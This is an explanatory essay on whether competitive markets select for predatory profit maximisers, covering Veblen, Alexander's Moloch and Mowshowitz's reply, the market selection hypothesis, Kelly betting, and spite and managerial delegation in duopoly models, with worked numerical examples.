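# Do Competitive Markets Favour Predatory Optimisers?

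## What does the claim say?

Critics of capitalism, some economists and many AI risk researchers hold some version of the view that competitive markets favour predatory optimisers. A predatory optimiser is an organisation or AI agent that pursues one goal single-mindedly and gains by taking from customers, workers, rivals or shared resources instead of by serving them. They argue that firms that put profit ahead of everything else earn more than firms that also spend money on their staff's comfort or on keeping the local river clean. The more profitable firms expand and attract imitators, while the others lose ground until they change their habits or close. Because some of the most profitable things a firm can do involve taking from people, the surviving firms, in this view, are predatory optimisers.

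If the view is right, appointing kinder managers achieves little, because less kind competitors will take their customers, and only rules that bind every competitor can help. If it is wrong, or right only in some industries, a firm's character and the people who run it can make a lasting difference.

The view bundles together four claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. Competition selects for maximisers. Firms that go after profit alone outgrow and outlast firms that give some of it up for other ends.
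2. Maximisers find predation profitable. The best-paying actions open to such a firm include some that harm the people it deals with.
3. Predators displace everyone else, instead of settling at some share of the market and living beside other firms.
4. The obstacles weaken as agents become more capable. Ignorance, slow managers and watchful customers may have held the process back so far, but they count for less as firms and machines get better at finding profitable actions.

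If competition selects for maximisers but predation does not pay, the market fills with hard-nosed firms that treat their customers well because it is profitable, which is roughly what defenders of free markets have in mind. If predation pays but predators cannot displace anyone, swindlers persist as a nuisance of fairly steady size. The claim about capability, unlike the others, helps to answer what looks like a strong objection to the whole view, namely that markets are very old and plenty of decent firms survive in them. Someone who believes that the obstacles are weakening can accept this and reply that the process has merely been slow.

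### How market selection works, and how fast

Market selection is the process by which organisations that earn more grow and are copied, while those that lose money shrink or close. It requires variation, copying and unequal growth. For example, the cafés in a town must differ in ways that affect their earnings, such as paying staff above the going rate or buying cheaper beans. These habits must last and spread, either because a café carries them into a new branch or because a competitor imitates them. The cafés with more profitable habits must also grow faster than the rest.

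The process stops if any one of these is missing. If all the cafés are identical, there is nothing to select among. If every café changed its habits at random each January, last year's success would have no bearing on next year's. And if a successful owner spends her profits on a boat instead of a second branch, her way of running a café doesn't spread.

The speed of selection through growth alone depends on the size of the gap between growth rates. Let two types of firm start with equal shares of a market, and let one grow at a yearly rate g and the other at a slower rate h. After t years the ratio of their sizes is

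((1 + g) / (1 + h))^t

The faster type holds 99% of the market once that ratio reaches 99, so the time needed is

t = ln 99 / ln((1 + g) / (1 + h))

If both types start with half the market and grow at 5% and 4% a year, the numerator is about 4.595 and the denominator about 0.00957, so the faster type takes about 480 years to reach 99%. After 50 years it still has only about 62%. With growth of 15% against 5% and the same even start, the denominator rises to about 0.091 and the time falls to about 50 years. A faster type that starts with 1% of the market needs twice as long in each case, because growing from 1% to half takes as long as growing from half to 99%.

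Few industries keep the same technology, laws and customers for 480 years, so a small advantage that works only through growth will usually disappear with the conditions that created it, long before it has transformed the industry. A ten-point advantage might well transform the industry before those conditions change.

The calculation leaves out two things that could shorten the wait. The slower-growing type may be losing money, and if it shrinks by 5% a year while its rival grows by 5%, the wait falls to about 46 years. Copying can also spread a habit faster than growth does, since a manager who notices a rival's trick can adopt it the next month. But the calculation also assumes that the growth gap stays constant. If the advantage shrinks as more firms adopt the profitable habit, the habit may stop spreading well short of 99%.

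### Maximisers and predators

A profit maximiser is a firm that takes whichever available action yields the most profit, whether or not anyone in it intends this. A baker who cares only about bread, for example, might start work at four because the dough needs it and charge what her mother charged. If these happen to be the hours and prices a good accountant would have picked, she behaves as if profit were her goal. Her neighbour might think only about money but open his shop in the wrong street. Selection acts on what firms earn, so it favours the baker. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Armen Alchian, 1950) builds an account of the firm on this point. A market could in principle fill with profit maximisers and contain no greedy people. The presence of greedy people in business is also not evidence that selection put them there.

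Predation is gaining by taking from others instead of by serving them. Hard competition can ruin people too, but it works differently. When a supermarket opens opposite a small grocer and sells the same milk for less because it buys in bulk, the grocer may go under, yet the supermarket has won by offering shoppers something they prefer. When a garage tells a driver that her perfectly good brake pads need replacing, she pays for nothing, and her loss is the source of the garage's gain. (Economists often keep the word "predation" for one special case, selling below cost to drive out a rival.)

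A rough test is whether the other party would still agree to the deal if she knew what the firm knows and had other options. It is rough because it misses people outside the deal, such as those who live downstream of a factory.

### Veblen on business and industry

The American economist Thorstein Veblen made an early and unusually blunt version of the predation claim in *The Theory of Business Enterprise* (1904). He separated industry, the making of useful things, from business, the making of money by buying and selling. He described modern industry as a chain of processes so closely linked that a disturbance at one point brings gains to some owners and losses to others. A large operator who trades on these shifts gains according to the size of the disturbance, so he does not care whether it helps or harms the system as a whole, much as a grain speculator can profit whether prices rise or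 fall.

Veblen also held that these men have an interest in making disturbances large and frequent. When one of them wanted to combine several plants or railways under his control, he commonly began by making it hard for the existing owners to operate separately. The winner was usually the side that could "inflict or endure the greater pecuniary damage."

Veblen also qualified his thesis. Once a "captain of industry" controls a large part of the system and means to keep it, he earns more when it runs smoothly. On this account, predation occurs mainly during the struggle for control and among owners who plan to sell soon.

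His evidence is thin. He judged that pecuniary coercion figured in appreciably more than half of the dealings in question, but he gave no count and relied on common knowledge about the railway and industrial combinations of his day. He explained business men's pursuit of gain by selection at entry rather than by competition, writing that people who do not want to increase their possessions do not go into business. He did anticipate the claim about growing capability. He thought plain productive efficiency had been the main element of success when workshops were small and scattered, and that manipulation began to pay as industry became more tightly connected.

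James Broughel, writing for Econlib in 2024, traces a milder complaint to Veblen, who argued in 1899 that competition draws on "ferocity and cunning". Broughel is concerned about waste. Two executives who spend years trying to outshine each other for one post may add little for anyone else. Their rivalry is wasteful even if neither takes anything from anyone.

### The lake with a thousand fish farms

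Many people in AI safety know the claim best from Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander, a blogger, took the name from the devouring god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and used it for situations in which everyone follows their own incentives and ends up worse off. He argues that when people compete over one thing, they eventually get a chance to gain an advantage by sacrificing something else. Those who take it prosper, and the rest have to follow. Once everyone has done so, nobody has an advantage and the thing they sacrificed is gone.

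In one of his scenarios, which he carried over from his *Non-Libertarian FAQ* (reposted on Slate Star Codex in 2017), a thousand identical fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so if all thousand pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm installs one, each earns $700 a month.

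Let k be the number of farms that have switched their filters off. A farm with its filter off earns 1,000 − k dollars, and a farm with its filter on earns 700 − k. The first owner to switch off, whom Alexander calls Steve, therefore earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others see this and copy him. Once 300 have switched off, the polluters earn $700, the same as when everyone filtered, and each further switch leaves every farm below that amount. At 400, the polluters earn $600 and the filter users $300. Whatever the others do, an owner still gains $299 by switching off, because he saves $300 and does himself $1 of damage, and he costs the other 999 farms $999 in total.

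Steve might then propose a pact, which everyone but Mike signs. Mike now earns $999 while everyone else earns $699, and the pact unravels in the same way. Dividing the lake into private plots doesn't help either, because the waste drifts across the boundaries. Alexander's remedy is an authority that can force everyone to filter. His real-world example is the collapse of the northern cod fishery off Canada, where no fisherman wanted to catch less because his competitors would have caught more.

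The example clearly models three of the four claims. Polluting pays, it takes from a shared resource, and it spreads to the whole lake. But it spreads only by copying, as no farm has to close, and it reaches every farm because Alexander sets the polluter's advantage at $300 however many others pollute. The model has no fines, no neighbours who shun polluters, and no buyers who will pay more for fish from clean water.

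Alexander answers the point about buyers in the same FAQ by imagining a company with a million customers, each spending $100 a year, that makes an extra $10 million from some appalling practice. A customer who leaves pays $50 more elsewhere and costs the company $100, so unless about 100,000 others leave too, she has inconvenienced herself for nothing.

Another of the essay's scenarios involves business closure as well as copying. Alexander describes a garment maker in a highly competitive trade who would like to pay his workers more but can't, because his prices would rise and cheaper rivals would bankrupt him. Many of those rivals may be decent people in the same position. Alexander stresses that this differs from the complaint that capitalists are greedy. Some are, but when competition is intense enough, their greed makes no difference, because anyone who holds back is replaced by someone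 who doesn't.

### Mowshowitz's reply

The claim depends heavily on competition being "sufficiently intense", and the best-known reply, *Moloch Hasn't Won* by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, challenges that condition. Mowshowitz goes through Alexander's fourteen scenarios and observes that the world mostly does not look like them. Most employers pay more than the minimum wage, and most communities get most people to contribute. In another of the scenarios, coffee growers find a pesticide that raises yields but sickens customers who have no way of knowing about it, and Mowshowitz replies that coffee does not keep turning out to be poisoned.

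In *Perfect Competition*, the next essay in the series, Mowshowitz argues that people who despair in this way are picturing a textbook extreme. Perfect competition requires many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, complete knowledge, no transport costs and no restrictions on trade. Under those conditions, price falls to the cost of making one more unit, and a firm has nothing left to spend on anything but survival. He grants that such a market would destroy everything its participants value except the thing they compete on. But if even one condition fails, price can stay above cost, and a firm can use the difference to pay its workers better or run a filter. He thinks markets close to the extreme are rare.

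He concedes that some markets are worse for firms than perfect competition. Ride-hailing companies and, at times, airlines have spent heavily in the hope of dominating later, only to produce more than the market could pay for and have no easy way out. He also argues that steady decay is not inevitable, because a system with no surplus stops maintaining its infrastructure and raising its children, so it collapses at the next shock and makes room for something else.

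Mowshowitz's list of reassuring facts consists of impressions without measurements, and it shows only that the process has not finished, not whether it is under way. Some of the items also depend heavily on law, such as the food safety rules that help keep poison out of coffee, and Alexander had already named coordination, by governments or otherwise, as the one dependable defence. Alexander's other defences are spare resources, physical limits on how much anyone can gain from cruelty, and the fact that firms often compete to supply things people want. He expects all three to fail as technology advances. Mowshowitz concedes much of this for the far future, and says outright that his reassurance would not hold against an artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do most of what people can. The two men therefore disagree mainly about how near today's markets are to the extreme.

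The definition of perfect competition also creates a difficulty for the claim, though neither of them dwells on it. Competition selects most strongly for maximisers when buyers are fully informed, but fully informed buyers do not drink poisoned coffee or pay for brake pads they do not need. Conditions that strengthen the first of the four claims can therefore weaken the second, at least where the victims are customers. Buyers' knowledge can protect fish farmers who share a lake, or garment workers with nowhere else to go, only if the buyers also care about them.

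Better technology could leave buyers better informed about prices but worse informed about harms. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (2024), a page by a research group that studies the future of AI, gives an example of each. Shoppers today do not compare prices very closely, which leaves firms some leeway to treat their staff well, and AI tools that always find the lowest price could remove that leeway. AI could also help a company find pesticides whose harms are harder to trace back to it. A firm that faced both changes would be under more pressure to cut corners and less likely to be caught.

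## Does competition leave only profit maximisers standing?

Economists have argued over the first of the four claims for more than seventy years, mostly because their standard theory assumes that firms maximise profit. Critics objected that managers have neither the information nor the tools to calculate how to do this. Defenders replied that managers' methods don't matter, because the market drives out firms that don't act like maximisers. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) trace this debate and recall coining the phrase "market selection hypothesis" when they began working on it in 1981.

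The hypothesis has two parts: firms that do not maximise profit disappear, and the market ends up behaving as if it contained only maximisers, with the prices and output that textbooks predict. A market might lose all its non-maximisers and still never reach those prices and output.

### From Alchian's race to Friedman's natural selection

Alchian argued that a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, and that it earns one by doing better than its actual rivals, however badly they all perform. If every café in a town overpays for its beans, the one that overpays least will do well. He also doubted that "maximise profit" could guide anyone who faces uncertainty. If one plan has a higher average outcome but could end in ruin, and another has a lower average but little risk, the instruction to maximise profit does not determine which to choose.

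Luck plays a large part in his account. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. He also borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair plays until both players have won the same number of tosses. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A firm's long survival is therefore weak evidence of skill unless we know how many firms started out with it.

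Firms also copy whatever the successful ones seem to have in common, such as a customary mark-up, and they experiment. Alchian did not expect experiments to lead them to the best option. He compared a firm to a short-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to go down first to reach the top of the heap. If selection works this way, a fish farm that keeps its filter running can last indefinitely, as long as its competitors waste at least as much on something else.

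Stephen Enke strengthened the hypothesis in 1951. He argued that where firms compete actively, rivals raise the standard until only firms that maximise profit, or come close to it, can earn enough to stay open (Blume and Easley 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). An economist could then predict the behaviour of the whole industry as if every firm knew how to maximise its long-run profit.

Friedman (1953) gave the argument its best-known form. He argued that a business that behaves like a maximiser, for whatever reason, prospers and gains the means to expand, while one that doesn't loses resources and survives only on money from outside. He gave little weight to surveys in which businessmen described how they set prices, comparing them to asking octogenarians how they account for their long lives.

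Enke and Friedman did not write down a model, but Sidney Winter did in his doctoral dissertation, finished in 1964. By then there were already signs that real firms do not maximise. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), Winter reports that the conclusion was sensitive to several assumptions that Friedman had not mentioned.

Winter and Richard Nelson later described a case in which the hypothesis holds, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their case, prices are fixed, every firm has access to the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting what they earn. One way of running a firm is then the most profitable whatever other firms do, so the firms that use it grow fastest and come to dominate. Later economists tested the hypothesis without these simplifications, and each one they dropped changed the answer.

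### Why a dividend maximiser eventually goes bankrupt

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, took up the case that had worried Alchian, a firm with uncertain earnings. In their model the firm holds a reserve of cash. Earnings add to it or drain it at random, with an average of m a year and a variance of s, and payments to the owners reduce it. If the firm starts with a reserve of y, its reserve at time t is

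Y(t) = y + X(t) − W(t)

where X(t) is everything the firm has earned so far and W(t) is everything it has paid out. The firm fails when the reserve reaches zero. Profit means the expected total of the payments, with later payments discounted at an interest rate r. Dutta and Radner considered counting earnings as profit instead, but a firm that maximised discounted earnings would keep every dollar in order to postpone failure, and its investors would never receive anything.

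A maximising owner has to decide whether to take each dollar or leave it in the reserve, where it may one day save the firm from bankruptcy. The larger the reserve, the less value another dollar adds. At a certain level, which Dutta and Radner call b*, an extra dollar in the reserve is worth exactly one dollar to the owner. The owner therefore takes nothing while the reserve is below b* and withdraws any excess over b* at once.

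This policy makes bankruptcy certain. The reserve never rises above b*, so a long enough run of losses can always empty it. Each time the reserve returns to b*, the firm faces the same nonzero chance that the next run of losses will bankrupt it, so it eventually fails. Dutta and Radner prove that the expected time to bankruptcy is finite.

Now suppose that the firm pays out a steady amount w each year, and that w is less than its average earnings m. Its reserve tends to grow, so ruin becomes less likely as time passes. The probability that it never fails is

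1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s)

For a firm that earns an average of $1 million a year, with a standard deviation of $2 million and an interest rate of 5%, Dutta and Radner's formulas give a b* of about $8.4 million. If the firm starts with that much and pays out $500,000 a year, it has an 88% chance of lasting forever, whereas the maximiser is certain to fail eventually. But the maximiser's expected life is about 121 years, so its bankruptcy is too distant to concern most people. The result matters more in risky trades. With a standard deviation of $4 million, b* rises to about $14.4 million and the maximiser's expected life falls to about 26 years. A firm that starts with the same reserve and pays out $500,000 a year has a 59% chance of lasting forever.

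The firm's chance of survival is the same whether the money goes to shareholders or to the local river. If the steady payer in the safer trade spent another $200,000 a year on keeping the river clean, its chance of lasting forever would fall from 88% to about 72%. But in this model, a moderately generous firm with a growing reserve still outlives a firm that maximises dividends.

Dutta and Radner argue that some firms can attract investors without maximising profit, because they are more productive than they need to be to raise money. Such a firm can pay investors the going return, and its owner can use what is left over as he likes. For example, he can run the firm exactly as a maximiser would but leave his own share of the payments in the reserve. That money may keep the firm going after a maximiser would have failed, and from then on he can pay out less than the firm earns. If every new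 generation of firms includes a few like this, the long-lived ones accumulate while each generation's maximisers fail, and the maximisers' share of all firms tends towards zero.

The exception is a market in which anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Investors then have no reason to accept less than the maximum, so only maximisers get funding. Even a short delay in copying restores the main result.

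A more practical difficulty is that the model leaves out takeovers. A firm that holds far more cash than b* is worth more to a buyer who will pay the cash out. Dutta and Radner accept that the threat of a takeover could limit hoarding, but they doubt it would end hoarding, because takeovers are expensive. The model also leaves out competition for customers. Their preliminary work suggested that such competition neither guarantees the maximisers' survival nor makes their failure certain.

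The answer also depends heavily on what "profit" means. Nelson and Winter meant earnings, and Dutta and Radner agree that the market would select maximisers in a fully rational version of Nelson and Winter's model. Both pairs agree that keeping money in the firm helps it survive. Predatory firms could still survive this way, since a firm that hoards cash to outlive its rivals can treat its customers and workers as badly as one that pays the cash to shareholders.

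### When prices move with the mix of firms

Fixed prices are the other weak point in Nelson and Winter's case. In 1957 the economist Tjalling Koopmans complained that economists who justified profit maximisation by natural selection ought to model the selection itself. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) does this for a whole economy with no chance events. Each owner has one firm, buys materials today, sells the product tomorrow, and divides the revenue between his own spending and the next round of materials. Nobody can borrow, so a firm can grow only from the revenue its owner reinvests.

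The first part of the hypothesis is well supported here. If two owners are equally patient, the one whose firm consistently earns the higher return drives the other out, and only maximisers survive among the firms that use a given technology.

A less profitable firm can take over from a more profitable one if its owner is more patient and spends less on himself. If an owner earns 20% a year on his capital and spends a tenth of the total, his capital grows by 8% a year, since 1.20 × 0.90 = 1.08. If another owner earns only 15% but spends 3% of the total, his capital grows by nearly 12%.

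The second part of the hypothesis often fails, even when every owner is equally patient. Prices and output match the textbook prediction if the economy settles down with every technology in use, but it may never settle. For example, one firm might make mainly nuts and another mainly bolts, for buyers who want the two in nearly fixed proportions. If the bolt maker has grown too large, there are too many bolts, their price collapses, and the bolt maker loses heavily. The nut maker makes a large profit and expands until there are too many nuts. In Blume and Easley's version of this example, the swings never die out if a 1% change in relative prices shifts the proportions buyers choose by less than about 0.4%. If buyers respond even less, the swings become chaotic, and one firm's share of the capital ranges from about 20% to almost 100%.

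A second example adds two inefficient firms. The table gives what each of the four firms makes from one unit of material.

| Firm | Units of good x | Units of good y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

With a suitable split of material between them, firms 1 and 2 make more of both goods than firm 3 or firm 4 can make from the same amount, so an efficient economy would use only firms 1 and 2. These two firms take over the market when buyers are moderately flexible. But if buyers are so rigid that a 1% change in relative prices shifts the proportions in which they buy the two goods by less than about 0.12%, firms 1 and 2 both disappear and the inefficient firms 3 and 4 take over.

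A likely explanation is that firms 3 and 4 make a more even mix of goods, so a collapse in one price hurts them less. A firm that loses half its capital and then gains half of what remains has 75% of what it started with, and specialists go through such swings more often. When Blume and Easley let firm 1, which has better technology, enter a market that firms 3 and 4 already held, it lost everything even if it began with a third of all the capital. If firms 1 and 2 merged, their single owner would balance the two products and drive the inefficient firms out.

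Few pairs of goods have buyers as rigid as the four-firm example requires, so the example disproves a general law better than it describes ordinary industries. The lesser instability may be more common. Saint-Paul's *How Darwinian Should an Economy Be?* varies the strength of selection in a model where more successful firms multiply faster. Stronger selection brought the mix of firms closer to the best one at any given date but tended to make the economy less stable.

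Friedman might have answered that outside investors would prevent this by moving money to wherever it earns most. If every investor forecasts correctly, no inefficient firm ever opens, and the market has nothing to select among. But investors who forecast wrongly can keep inefficient firms alive for as long as their own money lasts, so this answer depends on whether the market ruins those investors.

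Competition does not always ruin those who fail to maximise profit. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, an investor whose forecasts would be correct if everybody shared them competes with one who always puts an eighth of his money into an inferior technology. The first investor takes over only if he starts with more than about 99.94% of all the wealth. From many other starting points, his share fluctuates between roughly 38% and 71% without settling, and the second investor keeps the inferior technology in business. An investor whose forecasts allowed for other people's mistakes would do better, but Blume and Easley think it unreasonable to assume that anyone knows that much.

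### Which investors survive?

A bet shows how maximising expected wealth can leave an investor broke. A gambler has a 60% chance of winning each round at even odds, so he either doubles his stake or loses it. He chooses what fraction f of his wealth to stake every time. Each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, so he maximises his expected wealth by staking everything. After ten rounds his expected wealth is 6.19 times what he started with. But he has money left only if he wins all ten rounds, which has a probability of 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The high average comes entirely from that rare case, in which he has 1,024 times his original wealth.

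The Kelly rule, from a 1956 paper by John Kelly, tells the gambler to maximise the expected growth rate of his wealth instead. Here that means choosing f to maximise

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

The answer is f = 0.2. A gambler who stakes 20% each time grows his wealth by about 2% a round over the long run. The table compares three stakes after ten rounds, starting from $1.

| Stake each round | Average wealth | Wealth after six wins and four losses (the median result) |
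|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.48 | $1.22 |
| 40% | $2.16 | $0.98 |
| 100% | $6.19 | $0 |

Someone who stakes 40% has a better average than the Kelly gambler but will almost certainly end up far behind if both play for long enough.

The odds in a financial market are not fixed, because prices depend on what everyone else is buying. Blume and Easley found in 1992 that the same principle still applies. The market favours the trader whose share of total wealth has the highest expected growth rate. A trader who saves at least as much as anyone else, and who divides his investments in proportion to the true probabilities of the outcomes, ends up with all the wealth. Traders with other goals, such as a different balance of risk and return, can pursue them rationally and still lose their wealth to people whose choices are irrational by any standard.

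For the same reason, high average returns are poor evidence that a type of trader will last. In 1990 Bradford De Long and three colleagues showed that traders with mistaken beliefs can earn higher expected returns than rational ones, because they take on more risk. Like the gambler who stakes everything, they may still go broke.

Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley (2006) found conditions under which the market does reward accuracy. The main condition is that markets are complete, meaning that people can trade a claim on every possible event, such as a contract that pays a dollar only if it rains in Leeds on 3 May. In such markets, if all traders are equally patient and at least one has correct beliefs, only traders with correct beliefs keep any wealth in the long run.

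To see why, suppose that a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Ann knows this, while Bob thinks the coin is fair. Each buys claims on the sequences of tosses they think likely and sells claims on the others, so Ann ends up with more claims on sequences with about 60% heads, which are the ones that occur. If both save the same share of their wealth and divide it among the claims according to their beliefs, each head multiplies Ann's wealth relative to Bob's by 0.6/0.5 and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5. Her relative wealth grows by about 2% a toss on average, as the Kelly gambler's wealth does. If they start with equal wealth, she has about 99% of their combined wealth after some 228 tosses.

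In these later models, traders choose how much to save as well as what to buy, and their survival depends only on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, not on their attitudes to risk. This does not contradict the 1992 result, because the earlier work compared fixed rules for saving and investing.

When markets are incomplete, the result can fail, because Ann may have no way to bet against Bob's mistake. If many people are too optimistic about a company, they push up the price of its shares. An investor who sees that the shares are overpriced may do best to save less and spend more today, but her wealth then dwindles while the optimists keep saving and come to own the market. Real markets are far from complete, since nobody sells claims on most of the things that could happen to a business. Norman also points out that both Sandroni and Blume and Easley take the true path of the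 economy as given, when it may depend on what people believe.

### Conditions for the hypothesis

The market selection hypothesis is most reliable in a trade with steady earnings and stable prices, where owners are about equally patient and anyone can quickly copy the most profitable firm. At least one firm must already have found the profitable method. The trade also needs many competitors, because where there are few, a firm that gives up profit can outlast the maximisers if it harms them more than itself, as *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989) points out. Street food or basic garment-making may come fairly close to these conditions, but shipbuilding does not, because orders fluctuate widely and a single yard requires a large investment.

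Outside these conditions, the models still do not favour firms that give money away. Money spent on a filter slows a firm's growth whether its rivals maximise dividends or hoard cash, and in a risky trade it also reduces the reserve that protects the firm from a bad year. But a firm that is much more productive than its rivals can pay for the filter and still grow faster.

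## Can a firm win by hurting its rivals more than itself?

A firm with only one or two rivals can get ahead of them either by earning more itself or by making them earn less. In a market with hundreds of sellers, earning more is the only way to get ahead, because nothing one seller does has much effect on any other.

Two cement works supply a region. Customers can't tell their cement apart, and each tonne costs $10 to make. Every morning each works decides how many tonnes to produce that day, and the cement then sells for whatever buyers will pay for the total:

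price = 100 − total output

If each works makes 30 tonnes, the price is $40 and each earns 30 × (40 − 10) = $900 a day. Neither can earn more by changing its own output while the other stays at 30. Economists call this outcome the Cournot equilibrium, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analysed such markets in 1838. Two profit maximisers who cannot make deals with each other should reach this outcome.

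### Spite

Suppose one works raises its output to 45 tonnes and the other stays at 30. The price falls to $25, so the aggressor earns $675 and its rival earns $450. The aggressor has given up $225 to cost its rival $450. This is an example of spite, which means accepting a loss to impose a larger one on a rival.

The sacrifice makes sense if survival depends on relative payoff, meaning what a firm earns compared with its rivals. If each firm owes its bank $500 a day, for example, only the aggressor can now pay. If both reinvest their earnings, the aggressor grows faster than its rival, though more slowly than before. But *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* points out that the spiteful firm is still less likely to survive than if it maximised profit.

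An output of 45 tonnes has a special property here. If the rival makes q tonnes, both firms earn 45 − q dollars on each tonne, and the aggressor sells 45 − q tonnes more than the rival does. The aggressor's lead is therefore

(45 − q) × (45 − q) = (45 − q)²

A square is never negative, so the rival can never earn more than the aggressor. If the rival makes more than 45 tonnes, the price drops below cost and the rival loses more because its output is larger. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, a rare alternative cannot displace it. In a market of two firms where the higher earner's strategy spreads, making 45 tonnes is evolutionarily stable, while making the profit-maximising 30 is not. But if both firms make 45 tonnes, the price is $10 and neither makes a profit.

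Spite helps a firm only against the rivals it is fighting. An investor comparing cement with other industries will see two firms earning $675 and $450 where each used to earn $900, and may well invest elsewhere.

### Copying the most profitable firm

Firms can end up behaving spitefully without intending to. Suppose that each of two firms copies whichever output earned the most the day before, and occasionally tries a different one. Both start at 30 tonnes, and one tries 33. The price falls to $37, so the experimenter earns $891, which is $9 less than before, and the other earns $810. Because the experimenter earned more than its rival, both make 33 tonnes the next day and earn $792 each. If it had tried 27 tonnes instead, it would have earned $891 while its rival earned $990, and the rival would not have copied it.

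Each successful experiment therefore raises output, until the price equals cost. Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, proved that if experiments are rare, this is the only long-run outcome for any given number of identical firms that choose quantities. (Walrasian firms, named after the economist Léon Walras, take the price as given.) The firms reach the textbook result of perfect competition, but none of them is maximising its profit.

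*Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2008) showed that the proof depends heavily on the firms being identical. For example, one of the cement works might have a small advantage unrelated to output, such as a rent that is $50 a day lower, with both starting at 45 tonnes. If the works with the lower rent cuts its output to 44, the price rises to $11. It earns $44 from cement plus the $50 it saves on rent, while its rival earns $45. The rival sees that the other firm made less cement and more money, so it copies the cut. In one-tonne steps, the two can drift down to about 20 tonnes each, below the 22.5 that would maximise their combined profit, and they can also drift back up. With small enough steps, any cost difference, however small, makes every shared level of output possible in the long run.

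Apesteguia and colleagues then tested this on 45 students in London. Groups of three played 60 rounds of a similar market, in which 20 units each would maximise joint profit, 30 was the Cournot equilibrium and 40 drove the price down to cost. The students did not know how their choices produced their earnings, but after each round they saw what everyone in the group had chosen and earned. In eight of the fifteen groups, one member received a bonus of 50 points a round. Simulated imitators earned over 35% more when one of them had the bonus, but the students did not. Students chose an average of 34.1 units in groups without the bonus and 34.7 in groups with it. The most common choice in both cases was 40, and profits were about 40% below the Cournot level.

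One explanation is that the students cared about beating each other. A fixed bonus doesn't change which output gives the largest lead, so people who maximise relative payoff would behave the same way with or without it. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues offer another explanation in the version they published in 2010, a mixture of imitation and other kinds of learning.

Sixty rounds may also be too few for people to learn anything better. Friedman, Huck and colleagues ran a similar game for 1,200 rounds. Prices approached cost within the first 50 rounds, but output began to fall after about 100. Almost all two-person markets and most three-person markets eventually came close to the output that maximised joint profit. Rivals who meet often enough can apparently learn to stop hurting each other, which raises both their profits and the prices their customers pay.

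### When the rival backs down

So far the rival has either kept its output fixed or copied the aggressor. A profit-maximising rival that expects the aggressor to produce 45 tonnes would instead produce 22.5 tonnes, which raises the price to $32.50. Because the rival cuts its output, aggression now raises the aggressor's profit instead of lowering it. The aggressor earns $1,012.50, compared with $900 when both firms maximised profit, and the rival earns $506.25.

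The rival will retreat only if it believes that the aggressor will make 45 tonnes. It has some reason to doubt this, because once the rival has cut its own output to 22.5 tonnes, the aggressor would earn more by cutting back to 33.75. The aggressor therefore needs a commitment, which is a visible and binding choice of goal or action that changes how rivals respond. A large factory can serve as a commitment, as can a manager who wants something other than profit. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed this kind of delegation in 1960, using the example of openly giving authority to a military commander whose motives everyone knows.

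In *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), John Vickers applied the idea to companies whose managers care about output as well as profit. In the cement example, an owner could hire a manager who values each tonne sold at $22.50 more than it brings in. If the other works maximises profit, this manager will make 45 tonnes and the other works will make 22.5.

But the other owner can do the same. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, analysed the case where both owners care only about profit and each first chooses a manager's incentives. Each owner rewards sales as well as profit. With the cement works' figures, both managers act as if every tonne were worth an extra $18. They make 36 tonnes each, the price falls to $28, and each works earns $648. Both owners would prefer to go back to $900, but neither can do so alone. An owner who switched to rewarding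 only profit, while the other kept rewarding sales too, would earn only $576.

Owners may not be able to set a manager's goals this precisely, so *Strategic commitment to pursue a goal other than profit* (Rtischev, 2012) also considers owners who can only tell the manager to maximise profit or to maximise revenue. The table applies the paper's formulas to the cement works.

| | Rival maximises profit | Rival maximises revenue |
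|---|---|---|
| Own works maximises profit | $900 | $711 |
| Own works maximises revenue | $978 | $778 |

An owner earns more by telling her manager to ignore costs and chase revenue, whatever the rival does. When both owners do this, both are worse off than if neither had.

A firm with lower costs can use the same commitment to remove a competitor. Suppose the second works' cost were $50 a tonne instead of $10. If both works maximised profit, the second would stay open, making about 3 tonnes a day. If the first works committed to maximising revenue, it would make 50 tonnes a day, the price would be $50 a tonne, and the second works would close. The first works' daily profit would rise from $1,878 to $2,000.

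These results count against the claim that competition selects for single-minded profit maximisers, since the firm that makes the most money is the one that visibly pursues something else. The other goal can even be a kind one. Rtischev describes a 1993 argument by Alan Blinder that a firm that values its employees' welfare as well as its profit behaves much like a revenue maximiser. Blinder suggested this gave the typical Japanese firm an advantage over the typical American one. A firm reluctant to lay anyone off will keep producing when a profit maximiser would cut back, and rivals who know this may leave it more of the market.

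### When gentleness pays instead

The direction of the effect depends on how rivals respond. When firms choose quantities, a rival that expects you to produce more will produce less, so looking aggressive is profitable. Firms that sell distinct products often compete by setting prices instead. If one brewery raises the price of its beer, some drinkers switch to the other brewery, which can then raise its own price too. Fershtman and Judd show that owners in this position want managers who are less keen on sales than a profit maximiser would be. Both firms then charge more and earn more. Sklivas (1987) likewise found that delegation makes quantity competition fiercer and price competition more like collusion.

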